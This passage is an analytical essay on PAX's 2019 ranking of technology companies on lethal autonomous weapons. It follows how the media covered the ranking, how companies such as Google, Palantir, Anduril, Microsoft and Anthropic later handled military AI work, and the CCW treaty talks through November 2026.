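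These are reasonable arguments for selling to the Pentagon, but they do not address the objection Kayser and Beck raised for PAX, which was to letting a system select and attack targets, not to military AI in general. Bezos could have supplied the Pentagon's entire cloud under a contract that excluded this use. Nadella's appeal to elected governments is the hardest of the three to reconcile with such an exclusion, since it suggests that the customer, not the supplier, should decide what is acceptable. But Microsoft did not apply this principle consistently, as it had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency.

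Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, raised a better objection after the report came out. He told GeekWire that companies did need a clear policy on acceptable uses of AI, but he asked where it would lead over time if American companies refused to work with the Department of Defense while companies in China and Russia kept working with their own militaries. PAX can reply that it never asked companies to refuse most military work. It did ask them to refuse work on autonomous weapons, though, and Etzioni's question still applies to that request. A promise by Amazon would not bind a company that supplies the Chinese army, so PAX needed a treaty as well as company policies.

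Max Tegmark, the physicist who was president of the Future of Life Institute, told GeekWire that he, like PAX, thought the large technology companies had the critical expertise. If they were right, a few refusals could slow a weapons programme even without a treaty, at least in countries where companies are free to refuse.

### After publication

The companies seem to have made no direct public reply to their grades. GeekWire asked Amazon and Microsoft for comment and said it would add any response, but its article contains none. The AFP story in The Times of Israel quotes no company. PAX had written that Amazon and Microsoft "might be" putting the world at risk through killer robot development, but AFP reported that, according to the study, they were doing so. A company that was not building such weapons had good reason to correct this stronger claim.

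A month later, Smith told *The Telegraph* that a "digital Geneva Convention" should govern lethal autonomous weapons and that civilians were already at risk, according to Computing's *Microsoft president Brad Smith calls for international convention*. Space Daily's *Microsoft President calls for urgent action to tackle rise of killer robots* (2019) also reported that he wanted governments to agree new rules urgently. His support for international regulation put him closer to PAX than the silence in August had suggested, but it was not a promise about what Microsoft itself would refuse to build. On 21 October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments* (2019) still named Microsoft among the companies at highest risk, alongside Amazon, Clarifai, Anduril and Palantir.

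## How the campaign used the report and what the firms did afterwards

PAX published *Don't be evil?* in the week that the CCW's expert group met in Geneva. Gronlund's summary for the Future of Life Institute appeared on Monday 19 August 2019. The experts debated policy options on Wednesday, and the news agency AFP published a story about the grades on Thursday. Newspapers in cities including Jerusalem and Hong Kong carried it.

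### From "may be" to "putting"

*Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'* (Ahmed, 2019) dropped the "might be" from PAX's claim about the companies. The South China Morning Post ran the AFP story as *US tech giants 'putting world at risk of killer AI', study finds*. PAX had found only that some companies with military contracts would not say what limits they set.

PAX was partly to blame for the exaggeration, because its press release made it easy for editors to drop the "may". The release left out the report's caution that a listed company was not necessarily building autonomous weapons, and it quoted Slijper asking why Microsoft and Amazon were "not denying" that they were developing them.

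Ahmed also interviewed Stuart Russell, who imagined someone sending a million armed mini-drones in a shipping container, with the destructive capacity of a nuclear bomb, to kill people of one ethnic group or political view. These drones did not exist, and PAX had not accused any company of building them, but Ahmed's story covered them alongside Amazon's bid for a cloud contract. Russell also said that because corporations were going to develop autonomous weapons, they could "play a very big role" in keeping the weapons from becoming widespread.

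Michael Klare's article for the Arms Control Association had a more accurate headline, *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, because PAX had mostly measured policies. But Klare confused the grades by putting companies that had military work and refused to answer in both the "medium" and the "high" group. He also wrote that officials at some companies were willing to work on "such devices", but Bezos, Nadella and Smith had defended military work in general, which is different from offering to build autonomous weapons.

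### What PAX asked of companies and their staff

PAX asked companies to commit publicly to staying out of autonomous weapons, to back this with a policy, and to keep employees well informed and free to discuss their concerns. The policy was to include an ethics committee, technology reviews and a contract clause, none of which PAX had required for its top grade. Kayser and Beck wrote in the Clingendael Spectator that the clause was especially important in work with defence ministries and arms producers.

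The request about employees followed from the Maven protest. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had left Google over the project and joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote that nobody should have to contribute to "increasing lethality", especially unknowingly. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, gave technology workers a list of actions, ordered by effort and beginning with signing a pledge, and offered to make sure their efforts reached international policymakers.

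The Campaign wanted a treaty between states, with company promises as a stopgap. Slijper wrote that states should take bold steps and that arms producers should act "in the meantime". The promises could also help in Geneva, because a diplomat who feared that a ban would hold back civilian AI would have a weaker case if Google had already accepted a stricter limit. But a government that opposed a treaty could equally argue that the companies were dealing with the problem themselves.

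### The sequel on arms producers

PAX timed *Slippery Slope* in the same way, publishing it in November 2019 in the week of the CCW's annual meeting. Slijper chose 50 arms producers for their military turnover or their relevant products. He graded four "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern", including Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon in the last group.

The evidence about products was stronger than in the technology report because these companies made whole weapons. In *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*, published by Inter Press Service, PAX gave the example of the Warmate 2, a Polish loitering missile that an operator controls remotely but can switch to a fully autonomous mode once a target has been identified. The Dual-Mode Brimstone, a guided missile, can search an assigned area for targets of a predefined type. PAX accepted that people still controlled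 both weapons but thought their makers had designed them to be able to operate without human control.

Slijper's key was also flawed because two of its grades overlapped. A company earned "best practice" by explaining how it ensured human control, but a company that worked on relevant technology and gave the same explanation could also be rated "medium concern". Slijper must have used some further judgement to choose between them. One producer's reply would have satisfied almost any standard, as its ethics committee had written a policy against any system that could fire without human intervention. Another said only that it complied with the laws of Singapore and UN sanctions.

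Slijper's warning about the Turkish Kargu drone soon looked well founded. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself.

### Attention without a visible effect

The report got plenty of attention, but no company is publicly known to have changed its policy because of it, and no investor or government is publicly known to have acted on it. Microsoft's Brad Smith called for a "digital Geneva Convention" a month later, but the company had used the phrase since 2017, at first about cyberattacks.

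Governments acted against several of the companies for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The European Union imposed sanctions on Synesis in December 2020 for supplying surveillance technology to the Belarusian authorities. These measures support PAX's decision to look at police work and make Megvii's "medium" grade look lenient.

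PAX's favourite example of influence was Google's weapons policy, which predated the ranking. In a booklet for universities, PAX (2021) presented the policy as proof of "the power of collective action by workers", but added that "the devil is in the detail" and that it remained to be seen how Google would implement it.

The survey may have had effects that nobody announced, such as a company lawyer drafting a clause after reading the questionnaire or an engineer turning down a job at Palantir. But PAX wanted companies to publish policies, and a new one would have been easy to notice.

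### Google gives up its pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped the clause that had earned it a "best practice" rating, less than seven years after adopting it. Its new AI Principles left out the list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but does not rule out any weapon.

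Google had been returning to military work well before then. The Pentagon cancelled the JEDI cloud contract in 2021, after awarding it to Microsoft, and replaced it in December 2022 with one worth up to $9 billion. Google shared the new contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which PAX had graded "high concern". In July 2025 Google was one of four AI developers to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff.

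Google no longer has the explicit limit that PAX had rewarded. PAX would now have to judge it on a promise of "appropriate" oversight. That wording is close to the Pentagon's formula, which Slijper and colleagues had criticised as undefined. None of this shows that Google has built an autonomous weapon. Staff can use a chatbot on GenAI.mil for paperwork, and the old clause might have allowed that too.

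Google alone could change the policy, so it offered little protection, but journalists did notice the change at once.

### The companies of high concern

Palantir moved closest to what PAX had feared. It became a main contractor for Project Maven after Google left, and in May 2024 it won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps soldiers find and select targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. A person still approves each attack, but it is unclear whether that control is meaningful.

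Anduril now makes weapons as well as software. It sells loitering munitions and has built an uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A, which first flew in October 2025 and is meant to accompany piloted aircraft. Palmer Luckey, one of its founders, has publicly defended autonomous weapons, arguing that there is no moral high ground in a land mine that cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank. His defence is an improvement on 2019, when Anduril did not answer PAX, but it is unlikely to have improved the company's grade.

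Anduril also took over Microsoft's headset programme in 2025, after the Army had raised its potential value to almost $22 billion. Microsoft remains a large military supplier, but it has shown that a cloud company can refuse a particular use. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israel was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft enforced its terms only after journalists discovered the use, which suggests that someone has to monitor compliance with the kind of contract clause PAX recommended.

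Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to the police in June 2020, at first for one year and then indefinitely. Its military business continued through the shared cloud contract, and in 2021 it joined Google in a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion.

PAX's grades predicted fairly well that Palantir and Anduril would do more military work, though this was not hard to predict in 2019 because both had built their businesses around military customers. Google's top grade was a poor guide to the military work it later took on.

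### The smaller companies with the top grade

SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai in 2021, so the assurance SoftBank had given PAX no longer covered its best-known robots. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including Clearpath Robotics, pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. This pledge is more specific than SoftBank's assurance and applies to customers as well as the companies.

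Hivemapper moved away from products an air force might want and now pays drivers to collect street images with dashboard cameras. VisionLabs became part of MTS, a large Russian telecommunications company. A change of owner or product can make a company's answer to PAX out of date even if no one breaks a promise, and PAX graded the answers only once.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2019 a company could ignore PAX with few consequences, and most of those that promised restraint had little military business to lose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, was in a different position in 2026. It had received one of the four military contracts awarded in July 2025, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission for any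 lawful use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

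OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy required human control. The Pentagon could weaken this limit by rewriting its policy.

Anthropic's refusal was the kind of commitment PAX had asked for, but Amodei gave a different reason for it. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. More reliable AI would resolve his objection but not PAX's main ethical one. The dispute also weakens the hope that companies can maintain such limits by themselves, since a government that wants the technology can punish a supplier that refuses and buy from a competitor.

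### The treaty talks

Diplomacy moved slowly after August 2019. That November, the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, but their 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Supporters of a ban then turned to the UN General Assembly as well, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favour. In 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not binding.

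The expert group in Geneva finished its work in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to the text (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, called the expert group's report heavily watered down. Both descriptions can be true, since a text usually has to be weak for 128 countries to accept it.

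The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates had to meet informally. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That was a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, but under its consensus rule a single objection could block a decision.

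Løvold described how the text was then weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. By two o'clock on Saturday morning the delegates had a draft mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions.

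Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States and Israel had also opposed binding rules. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The states now have 2027 and 2028 to produce an outcome, but they have not agreed that it will be a treaty or forbid anything. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by 2026. Activists told the reporter that armies had already used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few cases and not yet widely.

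Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that this would depend on the results of the next two years and on whether the majority had the political will to move. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Of the 21 companies that PAX had graded "high concern", 13 were based in the United States.
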